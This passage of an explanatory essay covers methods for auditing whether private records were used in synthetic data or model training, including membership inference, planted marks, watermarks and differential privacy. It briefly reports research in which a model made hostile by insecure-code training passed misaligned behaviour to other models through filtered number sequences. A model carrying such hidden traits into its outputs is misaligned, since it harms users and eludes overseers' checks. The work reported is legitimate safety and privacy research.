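The word-sequence results from the fine-tuned model need caution. For Finance, the paper reports that 11,942 of 20,491 matches (58%) came from the used half, but it gives a lower bound of 0.827 on the underlying probability. A lower bound can't exceed the share it comes from, so one of those figures must be wrong. The figures for personal details are consistent.

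Amin and colleagues report that 271 of the 763 matches in the Finance data, or 36%, are phantoms. That counts only the matches with held-out records, which are certain to be phantoms. The records were split randomly in half, so coincidence probably also produced about 271 of the 492 matches with used records, leaving only about 221 due to the records' use. By that estimate, about 71% of all matches would have occurred even if the records had not been used.

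Rewriting leaves a different kind of trace, which exact matching misses. Amin and colleagues used embeddings to measure how close each private record was in meaning to its nearest synthetic record, then tested whether closeness predicted membership. The AUC was 0.93 for New York Times comments, 0.86 for tweets and 0.75 for job advertisements. The canary test of Meeus and colleagues stayed between 0.51 and 0.53 on all the rewritten datasets. In one example, a commenter had complained that football's governing body would never void the titles of Colombian clubs owned by cocaine traffickers, and the rewrite repeated the complaint in new sentences, with the same clubs and drug lords.

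The high figure of 0.93 comes from a favourable case. It covers only the 5% of comments least like any others, and the signal weakened as the researchers included more ordinary ones. Each comment also had its own rewrite, which leaves the easiest trace to find. A vendor that rewrote Mrs Adler's letter ten times would probably leave a similar trace.

Some of the closest pairs are ambiguous, though. One pair given as an example of leakage matches a childcare worker called Richard Hunt, born in 1954, with a synthetic childcare worker of the same name, born in 1946 to different parents. The rewriting may have changed the details as instructed, or the synthetic record may be based on someone else's. Finding the nearest neighbour doesn't show which happened, so auditors also need the comparison with the holdout set.

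The membership test was much weaker on fine-tuned data. Its best AUC was 0.63 on Finance and 0.53 on Panorama. On Panorama+ it did no better than guessing, while the canary test reached 0.56. The canary test also scored 0.56 on the Panorama+ data generated with DP-SGD, where the holdout method found no matches. An ε of 10 allows a leak of that size. So the absence of excess matches shows that DP-SGD suppressed the copying of rare details, but it can't rule out other traces.

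### From a leaky pipeline to one named record

Suppose an auditor's test has a true positive rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%, both measured on proper controls, and it flags Mrs Adler's letter. A flag is ten times as likely if the vendor used the letter as if it didn't. If the odds that the vendor used it were even before the test, they are now ten to one, a probability of about 91%.

But suppose that the vendor used only 100 of the clinic's 10,000 letters. The test would flag about 10 of those 100 and about 99 of the 9,900 others. Only 10 of the 109 flagged letters were used, so a flag on Mrs Adler's letter gives 9% confidence. The same arithmetic applies to the matches that Amin and colleagues found, if each match counts as a separate record:

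| Evidence about one record | How many times likelier if used | Confidence if half the records were used | Confidence if 1 in 100 was used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag from a test with 10% true and 1% false positives | 10 | 91% | 9% |
| Unique personal detail in rewritten Postings (116 against 5) | 23 | 96% | 19% |
| Unique personal detail in fine-tuned Finance data (492 against 271) | 1.8 | 64% | 2% |

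If the vendor used one letter in 100, a flag must be about 1,900 times as likely for a used letter as for an unused one before the auditor can be 95% confident that a flagged letter was used. With a 10% true positive rate, the false positive rate can be at most about 0.005%. To establish a rate that low with the usual 95% confidence, the auditor would have to test about 56,000 control letters without a false alarm, which is more letters than the clinic has.

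The holdout test avoids this problem by testing the whole collection at once. The meaning of a positive result depends on who runs the test. A vendor that runs it before releasing synthetic data already knows which records it used, so it learns that its generator leaks. The clinic knows only which letters it sent. If the synthetic letters contain far more unique details from those letters than from the ones it withheld at random, the clinic learns that the vendor used at least some of what it sent. That may be enough in a dispute over a promise not to use the letters.

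Neither result identifies a record. In the fine-tuned Finance data, the excess of matches in the used half is far too large to be luck, but more than half of the 492 there were probably coincidences, and the counts don't show which ones.

The collective result changes the starting odds that the vendor used Mrs Adler's letter. If the vendor used the clinic's letters and its software processes whole folders at a time, it almost certainly used hers, whether or not any test flags it. If the software sampled one letter in 100, hers is still unlikely to have been used. Once the clinic has shown that the vendor used some of its letters, Mrs Adler could learn more from finding out how the vendor selected them than from a better test.

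### When nobody kept a holdout set

The clinic most likely sent the vendor everything and kept no control group. It could use letters written after it left the vendor as controls, but those would also differ from the earlier letters in date. *Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) recommends drawing used and unused records from the same period, because an AUC measures only how well a test separates two groups, not why they differ. The clinic could compare letters from its last month with the vendor to letters from its first month after leaving. That leaves few letters to compare, and the vendor may have built its dataset before that last month.

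Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, treat the problem as medical researchers treat a study without random assignment. They first estimate each record's propensity score, the probability that it belongs to the used group based on its content alone. A letter that mentions a drug approved last month obviously belongs to the later group, so a correct guess about it isn't evidence of leakage. The audit therefore discards most such guesses. It keeps every correct guess about records with a score of 50%, one in four at 80%, and about one in 99 at 99%.

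In a simulation where Cebere and colleagues knew the true leakage, an uncorrected audit overstated it once the two groups differed enough, and the corrected audit didn't. They also prove that no audit is possible if content alone reveals which group every record is in. The scores are estimates, which a critic can refute but nobody can confirm. The method also assumes that the auditor knows some of the records the developer used, which is what the clinic wants to find out. The clinic could still use the correction to test the hypothesis that the vendor used none of its records, since in that case the synthetic letters should not help to tell the two groups apart.

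Randomly splitting the data doesn't guarantee a valid test. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) randomly divided one blogger's posts into used, unused and control groups, then fine-tuned a model on the used group. They applied dataset inference, which pools weak membership signals over many texts to test whether a model was trained on a whole collection. When they compared the unused posts with the controls, the test wrongly indicated that the model had trained on the unused posts, with p-values of 0.002 or less at every setting they tried.

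Zhao and colleagues attribute this to differences in topic between posts. The test scored up to 25 snippets from each post, and snippets from one post share its topic, so the test probably also treated far too many observations as independent. The clinic can avoid that problem by giving each patient one combined score.

Their remedy is to generate the missing controls, as *PANORAMIA* (2024) had already done for privacy audits. Asking GPT-4 to paraphrase the suspect texts didn't work. A small classifier could tell the paraphrases from the originals almost perfectly, partly because GPT-4 overused words like "remarkable" and "moreover". So they cut the suspect texts into short snippets, trained a generator on some of them, and had it complete the openings of the rest. The real endings serve as the suspect set and the generated endings as the controls. The same classifier could barely tell these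 apart, with an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance.

Because even a small difference can mislead the test, they train two classifiers to tell real endings from generated ones. One uses only the text, and the other also uses how surprising the text is to the audited model. If the second is significantly better, the extra information must come from the model, and they conclude that it trained on the collection. Machine-written text tends to be unsurprising to models, so to keep the second classifier from simply recognising it, they let the classifier use low surprise only as evidence that an ending is real.

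On 16 collections of text from the Pile, an open training corpus, the method was right every time, both for texts the model had trained on and for texts it hadn't. Detecting use reliably in all the collections took about 2,000 snippets, counting real and generated ones together. However, four of the 16 unused collections had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, so the method came close to wrongly flagging them as used.

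*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested the method independently on four collections and four model sizes. With only 2,000 texts per collection, the method raised four alarms, all false, and missed all 16 cases in which the model had trained on the texts. The generator had learned too little from so few texts, and its endings were easy to recognise. With the original generators, which had trained on nearly all of each collection, the method raised no false alarms but still missed 9 of the 16 cases.

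In tests by Zarzecki and colleagues, ordinary dataset inference did better when it had real controls from the same source, with 28 correct answers out of 32 and no false positives. When the controls came from a benchmark's test questions and the suspect set from its training questions, the method wrongly identified two benchmarks as training data for an open model that had never been trained on them. Over all methods and settings, 201 of 335 answers were correct. The researchers conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace records of where the training data came from.

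The clinic's 10,000 letters would give a generator more to learn from than 2,000 short texts, but less than a large corpus. The method also needs the audited model's probabilities. An auditor who had only the synthetic letters would first have to train a model on them, as Meeus and colleagues did with word pairs. None of the studies of generated controls tested them with a model trained this way. For image generators, *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026) adds the precaution of making the controls with a different family of model from the one under audit, because images from the same family would look like training data even if the audited model had not trained on them. The results of Naseh and Mireshghallah suggest that this would help less with text, where the output of unrelated models also looked like training data.

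*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) uses strings that were already in the data and follow a random format, because an auditor can generate as many new ones as needed from the same distribution to serve as controls. If the clinic's software stamps each letter with a random code of 12 characters, each a digit or one of the letters A to F, the auditor can check whether the generator assigns higher probability to the real codes than to newly made ones. A real code that appears in the synthetic data is also strong evidence of leakage. Even if all 100,000 synthetic letters contained a random code, the probability that any of them matched any of the clinic's 10,000 by chance would be about four in a million, whereas the same calculation for phone numbers predicted 1,000 matches. Many vendors probably strip reference codes as routine cleaning before generating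 anything, which would remove this evidence.

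## What can an auditor learn from the final model alone?

Most outsiders have less access than any of the auditors described so far. The vendor releases only the final model, the medical writing assistant, and keeps its generator and 100,000 synthetic letters secret. The clinic's auditor can send the assistant prompts and read the answers. Some vendors' interfaces also show the probability the model gives each word, which most membership tests need.

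The synthetic letters are also a small part of the assistant's training. Another company probably pretrained the base model on trillions of words, and the vendor may have tuned the assistant further after training it on the synthetic letters. A sign of Mrs Adler's letter could in principle come from any of these stages.

### Influence through a second model

Developers have long hoped that training a second model would protect the private data used to train the first. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) tested this on distillation, in which a "student" model learns to copy a "teacher" model's predictions. The teacher trained on private examples, and the student saw only the teacher's predictions on other examples. The researchers then used 100 copies of the whole procedure in a shadow-model attack, which tried to guess from the student which examples the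 teacher had trained on.

The attack was less accurate on average than an attack on the teacher. But for 5% of the examples, accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on a set of small photographs and by less than 4 on hospital records. The attack used the predictions on ten other photographs to infer, with 73% accuracy, whether the teacher had trained on a private photograph of a red parrot. Only two of the ten showed birds, but most of the others had similar red hues, which a teacher trained on the parrot tended to wrongly associate with birds.

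This is an older result on small models, and the setup favoured the attacker because the student received the teacher's probability for every possible answer. A synthetic letter contains only the one word the generator picked at each position.

Text sampled from a model can also carry hidden influence. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), Cloud, Le and colleagues told GPT-4.1 nano to prefer owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and punctuation, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal in more than 60% of answers, up from 12% before fine-tuning.

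Harmful traits passed in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it hostile in unrelated conversations, and then had it generate number sequences. A copy of the original GPT-4.1 trained on those numbers gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, ten times as often as the controls. Training on the hostile model's solutions to school math problems had a similar effect (about 8%, against less than 1% for controls), even though the researchers had removed solutions with errors or signs of hostility.

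The effect appeared only when teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass traits to each other, probably because they share a starting point, but other pairs of different models could not.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps to explain the condition, and it has a direct reading for the clinic. Suppose the generator and the final model start from identical weights, and the generator takes one small training step on the clinic's letters. Write g for the gradient of its error on the letters, so that the step is w = −εg, where ε is a small positive number. The final model then takes one small step towards matching the generator's outputs on some unrelated text. If J is the matrix that describes how the outputs respond to changes in the weights, the outputs of the two models differ by about Jw. Reducing the squared difference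 moves the final model by s = ηJᵀJw, where η is its step size. The effect on the final model's own error on the clinic's letters is approximately

g · s = −(η/ε) ‖Jw‖² ≤ 0.

If a final model shares the generator's starting weights and learns to copy it on unrelated text, its error in predicting the letters it never saw can't rise, and falls slightly except in a special case. The argument fails if the starting weights differ, because the two models' training steps need not point in related directions. The theorem covers only small steps and doesn't give the size of the improvement.

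The influence may be fragile in practice. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the number experiment on open models, mostly Qwen2.5-7B. The trait passed only when they used LoRA, and only for some numbers of added weights. It did not pass when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before each conversation. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers before it was trained on numbers from a teacher that loved wolves. After training, it mentioned them in 50% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it. An auditor who doesn't know the vendor's training prompt could therefore miss such a trait.

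Both studies concerned traits that affect everything a teacher writes, which is very different from one fact in one letter. The closest evidence on single records comes from the auxiliary-model audit of the Enron emails, where the auxiliary model was trained on synthetic text, as a final model would be. That model showed traces of canaries that appeared ten times in the private data, but almost none of canaries that appeared three times.

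*Generated Data with Fake Privacy* (Akkus, Aghdam and colleagues, 2024; USENIX Security 2025) may seem to show a much stronger effect. The researchers had the open model Pythia-12B continue the openings of real Enron emails, then fine-tuned smaller Pythia models on the results. They gave each model five examples of names with email addresses, followed by a person's name, and asked for that person's address. The number of correct answers rose from 36 to 52 for the smallest model, from 41 to 53 for the next and from 48 to 58 for the largest.

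In a second experiment, Pythia-6.9B was fine-tuned on legal exercises written by Llama 3. Before fine-tuning, four membership tests on court opinions had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.53. Afterwards, the best AUCs were between 0.73 and 0.87. Those are the highest of 96 combinations of settings, on only 200 documents, but chance alone would probably not raise the best of 96 useless tests much above 0.6.

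The clinic can't take this as evidence that a generator passes private records on. The court opinions were already in Pythia's pretraining data, so the exercises mainly made it easier to detect text the model had already memorised. The email result is harder to interpret. An answer counted as correct if it closely resembled the real address, and a model that learns how a company forms its addresses can often guess one. In a version with invented names and addresses, which no model could have memorised in pretraining, fine-tuned models did about as well or better. The openings of the test emails also seem to have been used to prompt the generator, so some details may have passed through the prompts.

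The base model's earlier training on a person's details can cause phantom disclosures, and these experiments make that cause a more serious concern. If fine-tuning on medical text brings back details that the base model memorized, the assistant may reveal them even though the vendor used neither the patient's letter nor anything made from it.

### One record, seen once

Even a record that goes directly into a large model's training data is hard to detect. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tested whether earlier attacks had failed because they were weak or because there was little to detect. They trained more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 of them in each attack. With one pass over the data, as is common in pretraining, the AUC ranged from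 0.547 to 0.699. It did not rise steadily with model size, and was highest for the 85-million-parameter model and 0.553 for the 1-billion-parameter model.

Repetition mattered more. A model with 44 million parameters had an AUC of 0.620 after one pass over its data and 0.744 after two passes over half as much data.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to testing a real model against a perfect reference. They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose developer publishes its training data and their order. That stage covers 50 billion tokens and follows pretraining on 4 trillion. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one document from each pair to replace some of the official text. Their reference was the developer's released model, which was trained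 on the same data in the same order, apart from the replaced text.

The comparison between the two models had an AUC of 0.767 for documents that appeared once. At a 1% false positive rate, it detected 3.8% of them, and a refined score detected 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each source (such as Wikipedia or scientific papers) raised these rates to 16.5% and 31.4%, respectively. No outsider has a reference model that good, and tests without any reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of chance.

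Training on a document once leaves little trace for several reasons. An inserted document made up roughly one nine-millionth of the stage's training data, and training on it once made each of its tokens only about 2.2% more probable on average. Later training eroded that gain, and documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage kept at most 21% of their peak gain at the end. Related documents also made the effect harder to isolate. Scientific papers that the researchers deliberately left out became about 4.3% more probable per token because the run included other scientific papers, and inserted papers gained only about 2.3% beyond that.

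The clinic would face the same problem. If the vendor trained the assistant on letters from other clinics, Mrs Adler's letter would become more probable even though nobody had used it. An auditor who found that her letter was more probable under the assistant than under its base model would therefore learn very little about whether the vendor had used it.

Documents quickly become easier to detect when they are repeated in the training data. In the OLMo experiment, the gain grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and the test caught most documents at a 1% false positive rate after four to eight copies. A synthetic-data pipeline can therefore strengthen a trace as well as dilute it. If a vendor rewrites Mrs Adler's letter ten times, the final model trains on ten versions of her story, though these would probably be harder to detect than ten exact copies.

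Further tuning weakened the evidence but did not remove it. Banaei and colleagues put both models through the official later tuning stages, which turn the model into an assistant. The average gain shrank by 11%, and the AUC kept 74% of its advantage over chance, leaving it at about 0.70.

A whole collection is much easier to detect than one document. A test with a 5% false positive rate needed 13 matched pairs to detect use 80% of the time. It needed 14 pairs when the reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when the reference was the public checkpoint from which the stage began. An outsider could run this last version of the test if the vendor built its assistant on an open model.

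Those figures are for documents the model trained on directly. The number of pairs needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so if the synthetic step cut the effect to a tenth, the auditor would need about 1,300 pairs with a close reference or 8,700 with the public checkpoint. Each pair also needs a comparable letter that the vendor never had. A clinic that withheld a random tenth of its 10,000 letters would have enough for 1,000 pairs.

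### Marks planted before the data leaves

An owner can create fair controls instead of searching for them. Suppose the clinic writes down N different strings, picks one at random, and puts it in a letter about an invented patient. Later, the auditor uses the final model to score all N strings, for example by the probability it assigns to each, and ranks them.

If the vendor never used the letter, the model can't depend on the draw. Hold the model fixed. It ranks the N strings in some order, with ties broken at random, and exactly one of them comes first. The drawn string is equally likely to be any of the N, so

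Pr(drawn string ranks first, if unused) = 1/N,

and the chance that it ranks among the top k is k/N. Since this is true of every model that the vendor might have built without the letter, it is true overall. With N = 10,000, a first place has a probability of one in 10,000 without use.

The strings needn't be equally plausible. If they are parrot names, a model may always rank "Polly" first, but the clinic draws "Polly" with probability only 1/N. The chance of a false first place also doesn't depend on the model's size, its other training data or the number of steps between the letter and the model. It would still be 1/N if the vendor turned the letters into synthetic data, deleted the generator and trained three further models in a row. A pipeline that preserves the mark poorly only makes a true detection less likely.

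The proof holds only if the clinic fixes the list, the scoring method and the prompt before testing, and keeps the marked letter from reaching the vendor's training data by another route. An auditor who tries 20 prompts and reports the best result raises the chance of a false first place to as much as 20/N. If the interface doesn't show probabilities, the auditor can ask the model once to complete the sentence. If the model never learned from the marked letter, its answer matches the randomly drawn string with a probability of at most 1/N.

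Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, prove a more general version. Take any score that compares a model with a random choice somebody made, redraw the choice m times, and count how many redraws score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

(1 + number of redraws scoring at least as high) / (m + 1).

The clinic can use this to combine marks that are too weak to be convincing on their own. Suppose it plants 100 marks, each drawn from its own list. If its records were not used, about ten marks should land in the top tenth of their lists. The probability of 20 or more landing there by chance is about one in 500, so that result would be evidence of use even if no mark ranked first.

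Even when a model trains directly on marked data, a mark needs some repetition to rank high. In the OpenAI study of hidden four-digit codes, a code planted eight times would typically get a p-value of about 10% on the rank test if it appeared early in training and 0.9% if it appeared late.

One familiar kind of mark is the copyright trap, an invented passage that an author hides in a work, often several times. Another is the data watermark, a small random change, such as an added string, made across many documents. Both are suited to cases where a developer trains directly on the marked text, and they work badly when the text is rewritten first. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* that data watermarks fail once someone paraphrases the data.

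Such marks are usually less likely to survive a synthetic-data pipeline than a paraphrase. The generator would have to reproduce the string in its synthetic letters, and it seldom does this with random strings. In the Enron audit, random strings left almost no trace even after ten copies.

The clinic could instead make the mark part of a story. An invented patient could take up one of 20 instruments after one of 25 mishaps in one of 20 towns, which gives 10,000 equally likely combinations. A generator that rewrites letters may keep such details because they look like content, as Gemini kept some personal details in the job advertisements it rewrote. The auditor can then have the assistant score each combination as an ending to the patient's story. The detail still has to survive two rounds of training, so the clinic would need many such patients.

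Reinforcement learning calls for another kind of mark. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) concerns private documents that a system retrieves while answering and that its developer may then use for reinforcement learning. This training rewards a model for its answers, so the model may never be trained to reproduce the document itself. A mark that changes how the model behaves is therefore more likely to show up than a string the model would have to reproduce.

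### Watermarks on the generator's own output

The owner of a generator can also watermark its text. In a common design, a secret key and the preceding word determine how the vocabulary is randomly split into green and red halves before each new word, and the generator slightly favors green words. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting green words, which make up about half of ordinary text and clearly more than half of the generator's text.

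A model that trains on enough of this text can pick up the same bias toward green words, because it learns which words tend to follow which. Suppose the auditor collects 10,000 different word pairs from the final model and 5,200 end in a green word. Chance alone would give about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50. The excess is therefore four standard deviations, and one at least that large would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tries. The auditor should count each distinct pair only once, since a stock phrase that the model repeats 300 times would otherwise count as 300 pieces of evidence.

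The lean can fade with more training. Kuditipudi and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning often destroyed a base model's watermark. The auditor also needs the key, which only the party that ran the generator has. If the vendor used an outside company's model as its generator, that company might run the test.

A positive result links the final model to the generator, but not the generator to a private record. The generator favors green words whether or not anyone gave it the clinic's letters. The test could show more if the vendor had used a different key for each customer's files, since the clinic's key would then mark only text made from the clinic's letters, but the vendor would have to cooperate from the start.

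Kuditipudi and colleagues found a way to trace a model's ancestry without a watermark. Language models remember text from late in training somewhat better than text from early in training. If a developer shuffled its data, the order is random, so only models descended from that training run will tend to assign higher probability to the later texts. The researchers tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, and the p-value was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases.

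Auditors can also trace generated text to a base model using the text alone. This takes several hundred thousand tokens if they only look for overlapping phrases, or a few hundred if they retrain the last part of the base model's training run on reshuffled data. The test needs the base model's training order, which few developers publish. For the clinic, it could establish that the assistant descends from a particular open model, which would give the auditor a suitable reference model for a collection test but reveal nothing about the letters.

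### Tests that look for a corpus after rewording

Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* that membership signals weaken when developers reword records before training. Making synthetic data from private records involves rewording them, so an auditor may do better to look for what rewording preserves.

Huang and colleagues built their Distribution Provenance Audit around this idea. It needs only the final model's answers. The auditor first lets the model write freely, using prompts that contain nothing about the subject. Prompting it with the owner's own records would push any model, guilty or innocent, into imitating them. The audit then gives each word in the collected text and in the owner's corpus a score,

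r(w) = √f(w) · ln(f(w) / g(w)),

where f is the word's frequency in that text and g its frequency in general language. Suppose "pleasant" makes up one word in 500 of the clinic's letters, because its doctors write "this pleasant lady" so often, and one in 50,000 elsewhere. Its score is 0.045 × 4.6, or about 0.21. A word that is equally common in both scores zero. A very rare word scores close to zero even if it is a hundred times as common in the letters, so chance occurrences matter little.

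The last step compares the model's text with the owner's corpus by meaning, with extra weight on passages full of high-scoring words, and by the spread of word scores. Dividing the similarity in meaning by a penalty for differences in vocabulary gives a result between 0 and 1. To report that the corpus was used, the auditor needs a result that is reliably above 0.5 when both sets of texts are resampled.

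Huang and colleagues tested the audit on medical questions, conversations between patients and doctors, and court judgments, using three open models. Across the thresholds where it was stable, the audit averaged a true positive rate of 95.62% and a false positive rate of 4.38%. It remained effective when the model had trained on paraphrases and when it had learned from a teacher model by distillation. The table gives the similarity scores for Pythia-2.8B and Delaware court judgments.

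| How the model learned | Delaware judgments used in training | Delaware judgments not used | Arizona judgments, not used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 0.708 | 0.668 | 0.424 |
| From paraphrases | 0.680 | 0.676 | 0.474 |
| By distillation | 0.694 | 0.671 | 0.455 |

The audit distinguishes Delaware judgments from Arizona ones every time, but it also flags unused Delaware judgments as used. After paraphrasing, the scores of used and unused judgments are almost identical. So the audit can identify the source of a model's training data, but not which records from that source the developer used.

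Even the claim about a source depends on how different the alternatives are. Delaware judgments mention Delaware, and patients' real conversations differ plainly from the ChatGPT conversations they were compared with. It would be much harder to distinguish a clinic's records from those of a neighbouring clinic with the same letter software, the same local drug guidelines and doctors from the same medical school. The margins were narrow even in the experiments. In the weakest true case, the interval for the score began at 0.513, and in the hardest false case it reached 0.526, although its lower end was safely below the threshold. False positives also make up a larger share of positive results when misuse is rare. If one vendor in ten had used such files, about three in ten positive results would be false.

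In their final stage, the models had also trained on little besides the disputed material, typically 7,000 entries. A test on GPT-4.1 nano, a commercial model fine-tuned on 3,000 entries, gave similarly clear results. If the clinic's letters were one source among hundreds, their stock phrases would make up a small part of what the assistant writes, and the score would probably fall.

Tests that identify which model wrote a text are less robust. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, trained a classifier to tell which of seven language models had written a passage about financial risk. It was right 98.7% of the time on the original passages, 53.1% after a paraphrase and 29.0% after a rewrite into a different style. Guessing would be right 14% of the time. A neural classifier's accuracy fell from 96.0% to 9.4% after the style rewrite.

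Armstrong also let one of the classifiers decline to answer when several models seemed possible, but after the style rewrite it still named a single wrong model for 41% of the passages. Training on examples of the rewriting brought accuracy back above 99% for the kinds of rewriting the classifier had seen, but accuracy fell as low as 83% on a kind it had not seen. The classifiers told machine-written passages from human ones almost perfectly throughout, although the human passages all came from company filings and differed from the machine-written summaries in more than authorship.

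Armstrong's results probably differ from those of Huang and colleagues because a rewrite can replace a model's style without making the text less useful. Medical terms and the connections between symptoms and treatments make a medical corpus useful for training, so they tend to remain. Identifying the model that generated the text also wouldn't answer the clinic's question, since a popular generator has many customers, and most of them never gave it a patient's letter.

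Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership tests alone aren't sufficient evidence in a copyright dispute. They point to *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a US case over the use of books to train AI. The court ruled in 2025 that the training did not infringe copyright. It relied entirely on documents and the company's admissions, and considered no technical analysis of the model.

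## Does differential privacy settle the question, and can it be audited?

An outsider who has only the final model can seldom tell whether Mrs Adler's letter shaped it. Differential privacy lets a vendor limit in advance how much any one letter can influence the synthetic data or a model trained on it, and a mathematical proof guarantees that limit. But the proof covers the algorithm on paper, so the clinic still needs to know whether the vendor's software matches it.

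### Where the noise goes in

A differentially private table generator measures some statistics of the real rows, adds random noise to them, and builds synthetic rows from the noisy statistics alone. The count of adrenal tumours in Mrs Adler's postcode is one with her row and zero without it. To give that count a privacy guarantee of ε, the generator can add Laplace noise, a random number whose typical size is 1/ε. With ε = 1, the noisy count could easily be −0.6 or 1.8 whether or not the vendor used her row.

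Every statistic uses up part of ε, and in the simplest accounting the parts add up. If the generator measures ten tables of counts and splits ε = 1 evenly among them, each count gets noise of about 10. That noise barely changes a count of 400 women with high blood pressure, but it hides a single tumour.

Generators therefore measure only a few statistics, and they must also choose those statistics privately, because a link between postcode and tumour may stand out only because of Mrs Adler's record. *Privacy Vulnerabilities in Marginals-based Synthetic Data* (Golob, Pentyala and colleagues, 2024) describes how two well-known generators do this. MST measures pairs of columns, using half its ε to choose the pairs and half to measure them. For a table of 15 columns it picks 14 pairs, the fewest that connect all the columns. PrivBayes measures how each column depends on a few "parent" columns,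 and allows fewer parents as ε shrinks.

For text, the vendor can fine-tune its generator with DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each letter in a batch shifts the model's weights in the direction that would reduce the error on that letter. DP-SGD picks each batch at random, caps the size of each letter's shift, and adds enough noise to hide one shift of the maximum size. The cap matters most for Mrs Adler, because a model is bad at predicting a letter about a beekeeper with a rare tumour, so hers would otherwise shift the weights a lot. *UniAud* (2025) warns that a flaw in any of these three steps can raise the real privacy risk. The vendor then samples synthetic letters from the generator as usual.

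According to *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026), researchers first built private evolution for images and later adapted it to text. The method adds noise to a tally of votes. In the version that Aketi and colleagues audited, each record votes for the five nearest of 8,192 public candidates. The software averages each person's votes, scales them down if they exceed a fixed size, and adds noise to the total. Only that noisy tally determines which candidates survive, but each round of voting uses up more of the privacy budget, ε.

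### Why derivatives inherit the limit

If the vendor trains its writing assistant on synthetic letters from such a generator, the same ε and δ limit what the assistant can reveal about Mrs Adler's letter. Any fact about the assistant, for example that it correctly completes a sentence from her letter, would result from some collections of synthetic letters and not others. Differential privacy limits how much her letter can change the probability of generating one of those collections, and so the probability that the fact is true. If training involves randomness, the same limit holds for each way the randomness could turn out, and so for the average.

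Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro state this as the post-processing theorem in *What do you want from theory alone?* (2024). The vendor can distil the assistant, merge it with another model or train successors on its output, and the same limit still applies. No attack result in the earlier sections carries over as cleanly from one model to the next.

The inherited guarantee no longer holds at the same ε if the real letters are used again. A second generator trained on the same letters with ε = 1 can bring the total to 2, and ten such generators could bring it to 10. The theorem also covers only the copy of a letter that went through the private procedure. If the base model's training data already included information about Mrs Adler from the choir's website, the guarantee does not protect that information.

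### What each epsilon allows

The limit that allows a test to detect at most 2.7% of used letters at ε = 1 and a 1% false positive rate soon exceeds 100% as ε grows, and a second limit then takes over. Applying the definition to the outputs that make a test answer "out" gives

true positive rate ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − false positive rate).

The table combines both limits and ignores δ. Its last column assumes the auditor started with even odds that the vendor used the letter.

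| ε | Most used letters any test can flag at 1% false positives | At 0.1% | Highest confidence any output can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.11% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.27% | 73% |
| 4 | 55% | 5.5% | 98% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

These ceilings can be reached. If the vendor publishes the tumour count with ε = 1, an auditor who flags any value above 3.9 is wrong 1% of the time without Mrs Adler's row and right 2.7% of the time with it. With ε = 10, the noise is only about 0.1. An auditor who flags any value above 0.39 is still wrong 1% of the time without her row but right 99.9% of the time with it, so the formal guarantee at ε = 10 rules out almost nothing.

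Attacks on real generators do far worse than that. Golob, Pentyala and their co-authors built MAMA-MIA, an attack on generators like MST, which reproduce only the statistics they measured. The attacker runs the generator 50 times on similar public data and notes which column combinations it tends to choose. For each target row, the attacker then compares how common its values in those combinations are in the synthetic table and in the public data.

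Attacks on generators trained on 1,000 census-style rows with ε = 10 had an average AUC over 30 trials of 0.61 for MST, 0.58 for PrivBayes and 0.61 for Private-GSD, which evolves whole tables until they fit the noisy statistics. The attack on MST took 14 minutes. A shadow-model attack with 4,000 simulated tables took 1.8 days and reached an AUC of 0.60.

Golob and colleagues note that researchers often treat ε near 10 as reasonable. Results like these are the reason, but they show only that today's attacks are weak against randomly chosen people. The same kind of evidence earlier made plain synthetic tables look anonymous. Averages can also mislead, since *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) reports cases in which the added noise left the remaining leakage more concentrated in a few records.

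### What counts as one record

If the vendor's software treats each letter as one record and Mrs Adler has five, removing them one at a time can change the probability of an output by up to a factor of e^ε at each step. An ε of 1 per letter therefore becomes an ε of 5 for her, and the upper limit on the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate rises from 2.7% to 99%. A letter about her husband that mentions her tumour counts as his record, so it remains even when all of hers are removed.

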